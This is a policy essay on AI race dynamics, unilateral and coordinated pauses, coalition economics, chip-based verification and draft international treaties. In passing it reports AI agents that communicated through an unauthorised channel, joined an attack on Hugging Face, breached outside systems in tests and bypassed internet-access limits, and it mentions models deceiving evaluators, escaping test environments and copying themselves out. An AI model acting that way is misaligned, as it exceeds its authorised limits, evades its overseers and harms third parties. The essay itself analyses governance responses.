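Without safety progress, the pause helps only if it makes the rival less likely to win, which is hardly possible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives a similar reason for rejecting a pause in 2023. He argues that the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones, whereas current models provide plenty of useful evidence.

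A pause by a company that is well behind also does little to reduce the total risk. If q stays at 80%, the total risk falls only from 18% to 17%. In the original case, if q stays at 30%, the total risk falls from 13% to 9.5%.

The formula leaves out several things. There may be more than one rival. The danger may continue after the first developer builds the technology, because each later developer can cause a disaster too. Delay also does harm, such as making medicines arrive later. Finally, the formula omits who ends up with power over the technology, which is a large part of why Amodei doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first.

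Another problem is that each company makes its own estimates. Suppose two companies both have a risk of 10%, but each believes the other's is 50%. Each will see a strong case for staying ahead. In fact, if either company could halve its own risk by pausing, the total risk would fall however far ahead the other moved.

### Two models of a race

The pause formula treats the rival's carefulness as fixed. Game theorists have studied how it changes when everyone is competing for the same prize.

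*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so choosing more safety makes a team less likely to win. If the winner's safety level is 0.6, there is a 40% chance of disaster. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 minus its enmity. A team with an enmity of 1 therefore considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

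If everyone knows everyone else's capability, the leading team can afford a safety level of

lead ÷ enmity

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses 0.6 and the team behind it chooses 0.3. The follower could win by cutting safety a little further, but a victory with a 30% chance of survival is worth only 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is worth the same, since 0.5 × 0.6 is also 0.3. If enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%. If the lead disappears, so does all safety.

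A careful team that is ahead can therefore slow down to work on safety, but only by as much as its lead allows. The model also shows that more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger. More surprisingly, better information about capabilities can increase it too, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has reason to cut corners.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) replaces the sliding scale of safety with a choice between safe and unsafe conduct. Players earn a small benefit in each round of the race, and whoever finishes first wins a large prize. A safe player pays a cost and moves at speed 1. An unsafe player moves faster, at speed v, but has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its earnings. If monitors catch an unsafe player, it earns nothing for that round.

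Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 players who tend to imitate whoever earns more, and see which behavior becomes common. Some players always act safely, some always act unsafely, and others start safe and then copy what their opponent did in the previous round.

When the race is short, the prize matters far more than the benefits along the way. Suppose unsafe players move 1.5 times as fast and have a 50% chance of a setback. If the prize is worth 1 to a safe player who wins it alone, the average payoffs adjusted for speed are:

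| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player is safe** | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Player is unsafe** | 0.75 | 0.375 |

Two safe players get 0.5 each and two unsafe players get 0.375 each, so both would prefer that everyone be safe. But each player does better by being unsafe, whatever the other does, and a player who holds back alone gets nothing.

Safe conduct is better for the players as a group if p > 1 − 1/v, which is 33% in this example. It becomes common only if p > 1 − 1/(3v), which is 78%. Between 33% and 78%, the players face a dilemma because they would all prefer that everyone act safely but need outside rules to get there. Below 33%, unsafe conduct is common and better for the players, though this comparison leaves out harm to bystanders.

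In a short race, teams that copy their opponents don't change these limits, because a rival that cuts corners may win before they can punish it by doing the same. With more than two teams, the dilemma covers a wider range of risks, because a single unsafe team is enough to win the race.

In a very long race, the benefits from each round matter more than the prize for winning, and safe behavior becomes common unless the risk of a setback and the chance of being caught acting unsafely are both low. If monitoring is weak, players who copy their opponents resist unsafe rivals better than players who are always safe.

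Frontier developers earn money from each model they sell, as in the long race. But many also expect AI to start building its own successors soon, which would make the first developer to reach that point very hard to catch. Han and colleagues note that talk about how close the finish is may influence the race. A company that warns of imminent self-improving AI may therefore encourage caution but also convince rivals that the race could soon be won.

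### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic has weakened its commitment to holding back alone. Its Responsible Scaling Policy requires the company to add safeguards as its models become more capable, and in earlier versions Anthropic promised to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped this pledge in February. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

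The pause formula and the model by Armstrong and his co-authors offer some support for this condition. A company with a long lead can stop for a while without raising q much, unlike one with no lead. Favaro and Clark's warning about less cautious developers rests on the same reasoning.

Critics saw the change as evidence that the company would not keep a difficult promise. The anonymous page *What's Happening Now* calls the change central to Anthropic's credibility problem. When Anthropic spoke in June of a worldwide pause, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think the call was genuine (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software blog Tech Trenches, called the June offer "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival would always refuse.

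The condition has weaknesses even if Anthropic is sincere. The company judges its own lead, and that lead is smallest when competition is fiercest, which is also when developers are most tempted to cut corners. A promise to stop once everyone else agrees to stop also differs from the copying strategy in Han and colleagues' model. A player using that strategy starts with a safe move, but if two companies each wait for the other to agree, neither will stop.

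### The pauses of 2026

Both Anthropic and OpenAI held back several times in 2026 without an agreement between them.

| When | Company | What it held back | Reason or trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| **February to June** | Anthropic | General release of its Mythos models | Their ability to find and exploit software flaws |
| **August** | OpenAI | One type of training for two weeks, and its largest planned run until 28 August | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face |
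| **August** | Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations and some riskier training, for several weeks | Followed breaches of outside systems in its own tests |
| **September** | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | An agent in training got around limits on internet access |
| **September** | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in safety tests |
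| **November** | Anthropic | Training of its next model until at least January, and general release of new frontier models | Protection against theft, alignment and detection of misuse |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the August pauses. They came after about 1,200 of its agents had communicated through an unauthorised channel in July and about 700 had joined the attack, according to an investigation by the independent evaluator METR, summarised in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports the September pause. A few days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to its flagship model, because the new model had not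 reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do.

Anthropic's November delay is different because the company says no incident led to it. It postponed pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, by at least six weeks. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* adds that smaller research projects continued, and that Anthropic separately limited internal use of one model during testing. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the company also moved dozens of technical staff into safety and security work and planned to add more than 100. In the formula, those staff are what might lower r.

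Outsiders can't check much of this. The blog Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the training start, and that Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is good enough. In October, the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. The blog sees this as a reason to believe the delay is real, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk.

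Pauses also differ in what they prevent. If a company withholds a model from customers, criminals can't misuse it, but the company can still use it to build the next one. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Doing so would not have stopped the Medicare agent, which OpenAI was running internally.

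### Whether rivals slowed

There is little sign that a pause at one company slowed another. OpenAI paused after its own accidents, and Google kept releasing models while Anthropic held back. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account that mixes news with commentary, counts four Google frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. In the same period the Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on one index.

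The companies that paused didn't stop for long. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay on slowing down, and OpenAI presented GPT-6 Sol minutes later. In November Anthropic released Fable 5.2, as well as Mythos 5.2, which was available only to vetted organisations. Its head of product management for research told CNBC that the company had called for "pacing, not pausing". OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but by late November it was publishing measurements for GPT-6.2 and another internal model, as thezvi describes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

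According to Freedom Bunker, METR found in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR estimated that AI doing AI research accounted for perhaps 80% of the speedup, although Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the speed did double, a six-week delay now gives up about as much progress as a twelve-week delay did before.

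Amodei calls the six weeks "very substantial", because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, a little under a quarter of a six-month lead over Chinese developers, and about an eighth of a twelve-month one.

It is too early to say that the example failed. Anthropic announced the November delay only at the end of the month, and a rival that wanted to match it would need time to change its plans. Nobody can observe whether a rival would have gone even faster without the example. But so far there is much better evidence that holding back reduces one's own accidents than that it leads others to follow.

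### Amodei's three steps

In September Amodei proposed a plan that starts with steps one company can take and ends with steps for the whole world. He wrote it because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He thought that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet.

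| Step | Who must act | Position at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Embedded evaluators** | Each frontier developer | Anthropic has started, and OpenAI has promised to do the same |
| **Democratic coordination** | Frontier developers in democratic countries, with help from governments | A voluntary accord on standards, but no agreed limit on pace |
| **Global coordination** | Democratic and authoritarian governments | Talks between the US and China |

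**Embedded evaluators** are outside experts with lasting, employee-like access to a company. They check whether the company follows its own safety practices, examine its training as well as its finished models, and report incidents. Banking supervisors sometimes work inside banks in this way. Anthropic committed to having embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

Evaluators don't slow a company down much, so the usual argument against acting alone hardly applies to them. They also make the later steps easier, because companies are more likely to accept a limit if they can tell whether others keep it, and evaluators could help check this, for instance by confirming when a training run started. The main drawback is the risk to confidentiality. Mowshowitz says both companies have in practice given evaluators less than an employee's full access, partly to protect trade secrets.

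Democratic coordination would add common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warns that some useful forms are legally difficult and need government support. Competition law is an obvious obstacle, since it usually forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

**Global coordination** would extend limits to authoritarian countries as far as governments can verify compliance. Amodei says the steps don't have to come strictly in order. Later sections cover how agreements among a few parties grow.

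An older proposal, Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing*, would let one company's discovery trigger a joint response. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause the work concerned, and the other developers would be told and pause related work too. Everyone would resume once adequate safeguards were in place. A company that reported what it found would therefore not fall behind the other participants, though it could still fall behind developers outside the scheme.

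### The replies

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry should pace frontier AI development and promised that OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observes that neither reply endorsed the whole plan. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, also expressed support. Altman's pledge to accept evaluators is the clearest case in 2026 of one company matching another's voluntary step, but it did not commit OpenAI to slowing down.

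Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, disagreed, telling AI companies to police themselves without asking anyone's permission or forming a cartel. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Meta had held back one of its own models, and he gave this as an example of what a company can do by itself. That example leaves out the harder case, in which a company has to give up its position to be safe.

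President Trump dismissed the idea of slowing down, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". Others suspected Amodei's motives. Brivael Le Pogam, the founder of an AI video company, argued that regulating frontier developers would let established companies write the rules and keep out newcomers. He also thought Amodei had not explained who would control the regulator. Rules that apply only to the largest developers are less of a barrier to small ones, but the concern about control applies to any body with the power to block a model.

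In an interview with The Indian Express, the analyst Poe Zhao explains that China's binding rules mostly apply when a company offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. Regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind such a service, but no outside evaluator is stationed in a laboratory while a model is being trained. A non-binding Chinese framework lists self-improvement, deceiving evaluators and escaping from test environments as risks, and recommends that developers check safety during training. China's approach is weaker for open-weight models, because publishing weights may not count as offering a service.

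When a reporter asked about the calls to slow down, China's Foreign Ministry said that spreading threat narratives and engaging in confrontation would disrupt global AI governance. Zhao reads this as a reply to the framing, not to any particular safeguard. Amodei had paired his plan with measures to block chip sales to China and prevent the theft of models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* likewise reports his view that a slowdown must not let China overtake the US. An invitation to match another country's restraint is much less attractive to Beijing when that country is also trying to keep it behind.

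### A limit that others could match

A company can match a rival's restraint only if both can measure it. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common limits and not cross them until they are better at monitoring AI. One measure would be perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text.

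OpenAI published its own figures on a logarithmic scale. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and reports that OpenAI saw major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics below 0.8. Pachocki expects more surprises between 0.68 and 0.70, but he did not propose that range as the limit.

A practical flaw in the measure is that a model's score depends on how it divides text into tokens. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total error of 120 units. A model that divides the passage into 120 tokens scores 1.0 per token, while one that uses 150 scores 0.8 and looks much more advanced. Developers could avoid this by measuring error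 per character on a shared set of texts, but they would still miss any abilities that a model gains after pretraining. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved greatly.

Pachocki acknowledged that competitors can tell from the figures where OpenAI stands, but said that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. The disclosure was a unilateral step, and rivals may hurry if the figures reveal a close race, a danger that Armstrong and his co-authors identified. Publishing information about safeguards would carry less of this risk.

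### When a country slows its own developers

In his November essay, Amodei asks Congress to turn some of Anthropic's voluntary steps into law. When Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it now waits 14 days before using that model to help develop more capable ones, with an exception for safety work. He wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

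A legal wait solves part of the problem of acting alone, because every American frontier developer would lose time under the same rule. It would bind no one in China. How much time the country would lose depends on how much AI contributes to research. Suppose a new model makes research g times as fast as before. A wait of w days then delays progress by

w × (1 − 1/g)

A 90-day wait sets research back 30 days if the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, and 81 days if it makes research ten times as fast. The rule therefore causes little delay while AI is a modest help. It causes the most delay when AI does most of the work, which is also when people most need time to examine it and when a foreign rival without such a rule would gain most.

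With a lead of 6 to 12 months, the US could make one such wait and stay ahead, but perhaps not several in quick succession. The lead could also shrink if Chinese developers learn from American models or steal them. Amodei wants to protect the lead with export controls on chips and better security. Mowshowitz thinks it is large enough to allow more caution than Amodei proposes, and that fear of China is a weak reason to reject a longer pause.

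Amodei has other reasons for rejecting a pause. He believes that AI's benefits are large and that companies can build it safely, and he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei does not explain how the company would find out if it was wrong. The same question applies to r in the pause formula, since a government that relies on developers' own estimates of their risk can't tell whether a pause is worthwhile.

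## How a small group's agreement can grow into a wide one

A developer or country that holds back alone may lose its position to a rival. If several hold back under an agreement, none of them falls behind the others. But countries outside the agreement benefit from the added safety without giving anything up, so each has a reason to stay out and let others join. Economists who study environmental treaties have worked out how far cooperation spreads under these conditions.

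### How many countries will join

A coalition of cooperating parties is stable when no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Scott Barrett studied stable coalitions in a 1994 paper on environmental agreements and in later work. A simple version of his model shows the main difficulty.

Each of N countries decides whether to cooperate, for example by requiring a costly safeguard. Cooperating costs a country c and gives a benefit b to every country, including itself. If k countries cooperate, the payoffs are:

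member: k × b − c

outsider: k × b

Suppose b is smaller than c, so that no country would cooperate alone, but N × b is larger than c, so that everyone gains if all cooperate. A group of k members will carry out an agreement only if k × b is at least c. The stable size is the smallest whole number at or above c/b.

With ten countries, a cost of 1 and a benefit of 0.4, c/b is 2.5, so three countries cooperate. Each member gets 0.2 and each outsider gets 1.2. If one member left, the other two would each lose 0.2 by continuing, so they would stop. The country that left would then get nothing, so it stays. A fourth country would get 0.6 by joining, half of what it gets outside. If all ten cooperated, each would get 3, and the world would gain 30 units instead of 9.

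The stable size depends on how much cooperation is worth:

| Benefit b (cost is 1) | Countries that cooperate | Each member gets | Each would get if all ten cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.9** | 2 | 0.8 | 8 |
| **0.4** | 3 | 0.2 | 3 |
| **0.11** | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

All ten countries join only when cooperation is barely worthwhile. When the gains from cooperation are large, two members are enough to make an agreement worthwhile, so the other eight can stay out without causing it to collapse. A treaty with nearly universal membership may therefore have achieved very little, because it required little that its members wouldn't have done anyway.

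### When two countries hold most of the capability

The countries in that model are all alike, but the United States and China are far ahead of the rest in AI. Suppose two large countries each give up 2 units to cooperate and provide 1.2 to every country, including themselves, while each of eight small countries gives up 0.5 and provides 0.2. If the two large countries cooperate, each has a net gain of 0.4. If either left, the other would lose 0.8 by continuing alone, so it would stop too. The agreement is therefore stable, and it gives every country 2.4 of the 4 units that full cooperation would provide, compared with 1.2 of 4 when three equal countries cooperated.

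The small countries still have no reason to join, because each would spend 0.5 and get back only 0.2 from its own effort. But each small country's effort is also worth 0.4 to the two large countries together, so they could pay that country slightly more than 0.3 to join and still gain.

This arithmetic works for safeguards whose benefits add up, but it overestimates the benefits of mutual restraint, which a single outsider can undo by building the forbidden system. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate how long restraint by one or two countries would last. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. They think a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the US paused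 alone. If the US and China paused together without enforcing the pause elsewhere, they think the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

A two-country agreement might therefore gain about four times as much time as a pause by the US alone, but other countries would still have to join within that time.

### Waiting until enough countries have joined

A treaty can be written to bind countries only after a certain number have ratified it. In the model with ten equal countries, if all ten must ratify, each country gets 3 by joining, while a single refusal leaves every country with nothing. With a threshold of seven, seven countries would join and get 1.8 each, and the three outsiders would get 2.8 each.

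Countries that set such a threshold are threatening to do nothing if it isn't met, and that threat is hard to believe. If nine countries have signed a treaty that requires ten, they would get 2.6 each by dropping the condition and going ahead. The tenth country can foresee this and stay out to get 3.6. The threat is more believable for mutual restraint, because nine countries that stop training a dangerous type of model may gain nothing if the tenth continues.

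But a high threshold also lets one country block everybody. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 names 44 countries that must all ratify it, and it has never entered into force because some of them have not. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, needed only eleven ratifications, from countries that together accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals concerned. An AI treaty could likewise set its threshold as a share of computing power, so that it took effect once the countries with most of the advanced chips had joined and no small country could block it.

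### Trade penalties and certification

In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed "climate clubs", whose members would cut emissions and make free-riding expensive by charging a tariff on imports from non-members. In the ten-country model, a country that joins pays 1 and gets back 0.4, a net loss of 0.6, so an outsider will join if staying out costs it more than that.

A small club can't inflict that much. Suppose each member's trade restrictions cost an outsider 0.1. Three members impose a penalty of 0.3, which isn't enough. Seven impose 0.7, so the remaining three countries join, and nobody wants to leave because the other nine would impose 0.9. The club grows by itself only after it reaches seven members. If two founders have large markets and can each impose a penalty of 0.3, they need just one ordinary member to reach 0.7.

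Robert Trager and colleagues applied a similar idea to AI in 2023. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes their proposal in a review of treaty designs. An international organisation would set standards for AI and certify the countries that enforce them. To keep its certificate, a country would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. The penalty for staying outside would therefore grow as each newly certified country restricted access to its own market. Because the organisation would certify governments, it wouldn't have to license thousands of companies itself.

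Scholefield and colleagues think the incentive would be powerful if the US and China both took part. They also cite research by Steven Hoffman and others, who found that treaties have worked better when they concern trade or finance and include ways to enforce them.

Trade penalties have limits for AI. Customs officers can stop a shipment of chips, and a government can ban a paid service, but anyone can download an open-weight model for free. Countries that impose penalties also lose customers and suppliers. If the US and China refused to trade AI products with the rest of the world, each would have to trust the other not to make secret exceptions for its allies.

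### Sharing the benefits

A club can also offer its members things that outsiders can't have, such as access to chips, models and research funding. Safety from a worldwide catastrophe isn't such a benefit, because everyone enjoys it. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and the sharing of benefits the most promising ways to attract members. Sharing could help countries that can't build advanced AI themselves, and leading countries may like it too, since it spreads their products to new markets.

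The MIRI team's draft makes such access conditional on membership. Only parties to the agreement could own or operate the chips and chip factories that might lead to superintelligence without supervision. A country outside the agreement would lose access to much of the hardware behind ordinary AI services. For a country with no hope of building superintelligence, that loss could easily matter more than the restrictions that come with joining.

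Sharing creates a safety risk when the shared goods can do harm. A country that receives thousands of advanced chips as a reward for joining could later leave and use them for its own training runs. This is one reason the draft would place the chips under continuous monitoring.

### Verifying compliance through chips

If members can leave a coalition secretly, it is much less stable than in the model, because the others don't know when to stop cooperating. Most treaty proposals therefore focus on computing power. Training an advanced AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are made by a few companies and use a great deal of electricity.

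The MIRI team's draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computational operations, a hundredth of the figure at which California's law starts to apply. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval. The time needed to reach the ban's limit depends on the size of the cluster:

| Chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100 | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations at full speed | When monitoring of such clusters would begin |
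|---|---|---|
| **100,000** | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| **1,000** | 12 days | Day 10 |
| **100** | 117 days | Day 100 |
| **16** | 2 years | Second year |

Anyone with more than 16 such chips would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in total in 2025. Authorities would find clusters this large through sales records, satellite images, electricity use, interviews and whistleblowers. The largest sites are the easiest to find, and they hold most of the chips.

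Better algorithms would undermine these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, 16 chips could do in 27 days the training that once took them two years. The plan would therefore ban some AI research as well, though Scher and colleagues admit they dislike this part of it. It is also the hardest part to check, because a government can see a data centre from space but not a conversation between two researchers about a training method.

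The chips themselves might eventually provide evidence of how they are used. Aarne and Petrie (2025) examine "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" in *Part III* of a series on the subject. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-resistant case with a second processor, which could prove to outsiders how people had used the chip or block forbidden work.

Rival countries would need to trust this second processor. If neither trusted the other's design, each could supply its own processor for every device, and the device would lock when the two disagreed. Inspectors would also take random devices apart. If they examined one in every thousand, their chance of picking at least one device from a compromised batch would be 63% for a batch of 1,000 and 95% for a batch of 3,000.

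This technology is still a proposal, and it would not cover the chips already in use. Scholefield and colleagues rank hardware checks as the least feasible of four kinds of verification, behind inspections, remote sensing, and customs and financial records. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the data centres.

### When two rivals would keep an agreement

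Faster detection helps because it leaves a state that cheats less time to build a lead. Aarne and Petrie use a model of two rival states to show how much it needs to help. In their model, a state that breaks the agreement may win lasting superiority over the other, whereas the coalition model assumed that an outsider only saves money.

They set the value of continued cooperation at 1. If one state secretly breaks the agreement, the other eventually finds out and an unrestricted race follows. Let W be the value of winning that race, d the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both, and p the chance that the state that cheated first wins if there is no catastrophe. Losing and catastrophe both count as 0. Neither state gains by cheating if

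W × (1 − d) × p < 1

As an example, Aarne and Petrie assume that winning is worth 1.5 times as much as cooperation and that a race has a 10% chance of catastrophe. The agreement is then stable if p is below 74%. Quick detection would keep p close to 50%, because neither side would have much of a head start.

| Value of winning (W) | Chance of catastrophe in a race (d) | The agreement is stable if p is below |
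|---|---|---|
| **1.5** | 10% | 74% |
| **1.5** | 5% | 70% |
| **2** | 10% | 56% |
| **2** | 33% | 75% |

If states value victory at twice the worth of cooperation, a 10% risk of catastrophe leaves little room for slow detection. A high enough risk makes cheating unattractive even for a state that is certain to win. That happens when d exceeds 1 − 1/W, which is 33% when W is 1.5 and 50% when W is 2. (The paper prints this limit as 1/W, but that doesn't follow from its own condition.)

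The same condition shows when a state that is ahead would sign. Suppose the leader has an 80% chance of winning a race. With W at 1.5 and d at 10%, racing is worth 1.08 to it, slightly more than the 1 it would get from an equal agreement. It would refuse unless the other side offered concessions that raised the value of cooperation above 1.08. If the leader thought the risk of catastrophe was 17% or more, it would sign without concessions. A shared assessment of the danger could therefore help secure an agreement as much as concessions could.

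The model makes cooperation look somewhat more stable than it is. As Aarne and Petrie acknowledge, most states would prefer defeat by a human rival to destruction by AI. If losing is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit on p falls from 74% to 68%. Nobody has measured these values, and two governments could estimate them very differently. A government that puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and expects to win would see little reason to sign an agreement, and a rival that knew this would have little reason to expect it to comply if it did sign.

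Aarne and Petrie also compare chips that only report violations with chips that prevent them. If the chips only report, both states keep large amounts of unrestricted computing power and could start racing at full speed as soon as the agreement collapsed. If the chips block forbidden work, neither state can cheat easily. But a state that found a flaw in the software might unlock all its chips at once while its rival's stayed locked. That would raise p, so the stricter system could be less stable.

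### Three draft agreements

Researchers have proposed several agreements in enough detail to compare. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a conditional treaty, in which countries pause a model's development only after finding the model too dangerous. Scher and colleagues published a complete draft agreement in November 2025 that would immediately stop large training runs. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) starts from a limit on computing power like the one in that draft and concentrates on how the agreement should end.

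| | Conditional AI safety treaty | MIRI team's draft | Finke's recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Members** | Must include the US and China to be effective | The US and China lead; all countries should join | Assumes NATO's members and China |
| **What triggers restrictions** | Safety institutes find that a model poses an unacceptable risk | The agreement itself bans training above 10²⁴ operations | The agreement itself limits computing power |
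| **Enforcement** | Each country enforces the rules at home | Sanctions, then sabotage or military force as a last resort | Mainly the harm to a violator's reputation |
| **Exit** | No rule given | 12 months' notice; the country must give up or disable its large chip clusters | 4 months' notice in extraordinary circumstances; ends after 5 years unless extended by 2 |

The conditional treaty requires the least of a country when it signs. Developers using more than a certain amount of computing power would have to accept audits of their models, security and management. AI safety institutes such as Britain's AISI would decide whether a pause was necessary.

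Its weakness is the trigger. AISI has stated that tests can't yet certify a system as safe. An institute may also hesitate to declare its own country's best model unacceptable, particularly if a foreign institute has just approved a similar one. In early 2025 China had no official national institute, although five Chinese organisations together did comparable work.

The MIRI draft would ban large training runs until researchers can show that superintelligence would be safe, which the draft says could take decades. An Executive Council, made up at first of only the US and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A technical body beneath it would set detailed rules, and either country could veto them. Medium-sized training runs would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese on-site inspector.

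The council could order an inspection of a suspicious site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. Every order would need consensus, which would make the agreement acceptable to both powers but would also let the US or China block an inspection of its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its intelligence services, whistleblowers and data from monitored facilities. Blocking an inspection would look suspicious, but it would be weaker evidence than what inspectors could gather at the site.

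The enforcement clause is the most controversial part of the draft. If sanctions fail, any member could sabotage, seize or bomb facilities used to develop superintelligence, even in countries that haven't joined. Other members would agree not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues prefer to state this threat openly because they think clear consequences deter better than vague ones. The threat may work against a small country, but neither the US nor China could carry it out against the other without risking nuclear war. Their own compliance would therefore depend on the incentives in the two-state model.

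Finke assumes weaker enforcement to see whether an agreement could survive if countries could not shut down each other's chips. In his scenario, a great power would comply mainly because a violation would damage its reputation.

### How a member leaves and how an agreement ends

Countries are less likely to join an agreement they can't leave, but if leaving is easy, members have less reason to trust each other. Most arms control treaties let a country withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea used such a clause to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and went on to build nuclear weapons, despite sanctions and many countries' refusal to recognise the withdrawal.

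Finke bases his notice period on how quickly an outsider could catch up. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build. If members learned that a country outside the agreement had started building one, a four-month notice period would let them resume their own work before that country finished. If no outsider could build one, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

Scher and colleagues want 12 months' notice because their draft requires a departing country to hand over or destroy its large chip clusters first. A country that gave them up would gain little by leaving, so one that wanted to build superintelligence would probably break the agreement without giving notice. The clause mostly affects governments that want to leave for other reasons and are willing to reassure their neighbours.

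An agreement can also end because it has succeeded. Finke surveyed earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found none that specified when its purpose would be fulfilled. For AI this gap matters more, because a permanent limit would also forgo the benefits of better systems. He considers several conditions for raising the limit:

- A fixed date is easy to verify, but it may arrive while AI is still dangerous, and companies could spend the last months preparing to race.
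- A period without AI incidents is weak evidence, because models below the limit may be safe when larger ones are not. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could also cause an incident on purpose.
- Progress in safety research measures what matters most, but experts disagree about how much progress is enough.

His solution is to postpone the decision. The members would spend five years creating an organisation that proposes conditions for relaxing the limit, and would then have to agree on those conditions. If they failed, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it lapse. This makes the agreement easier to sign, because nobody has to settle the hardest question first. But one determined member could end the limit, whether or not AI had become safe, by refusing both the conditions and the extension.

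### The case for starting small

None of these agreements is close to adoption. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for theirs didn't exist. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that global agreement on common threats, standards and enforcement is unrealistic while governments distrust one another, and that smaller groups should begin without it.

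His proposal concerns what happens after something goes wrong. AI companies have their own safety frameworks but don't know how other companies, cloud providers or governments would respond to the same emergency. He wants a public authority to keep a register of scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of a company's systems. Each organisation would file a plan in advance stating what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it has set aside. The authority would check the plans against each other for gaps and conflicts, and test them in exercises.

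Suppose a stolen model starts running on rented servers. The developer may plan to ask cloud providers to shut it down, while a provider may plan to wait for a court order. If both have filed their plans, the authority can find the conflict before an emergency.

One country, two allied countries or a handful of companies could set up such a register. Mengesha argues that lasting international arrangements often grow from overlapping small groups as their members learn to trust each other. The groups can start with different rules, but they need compatible procedures, such as a shared definition of an incident, so that they can connect their systems later.

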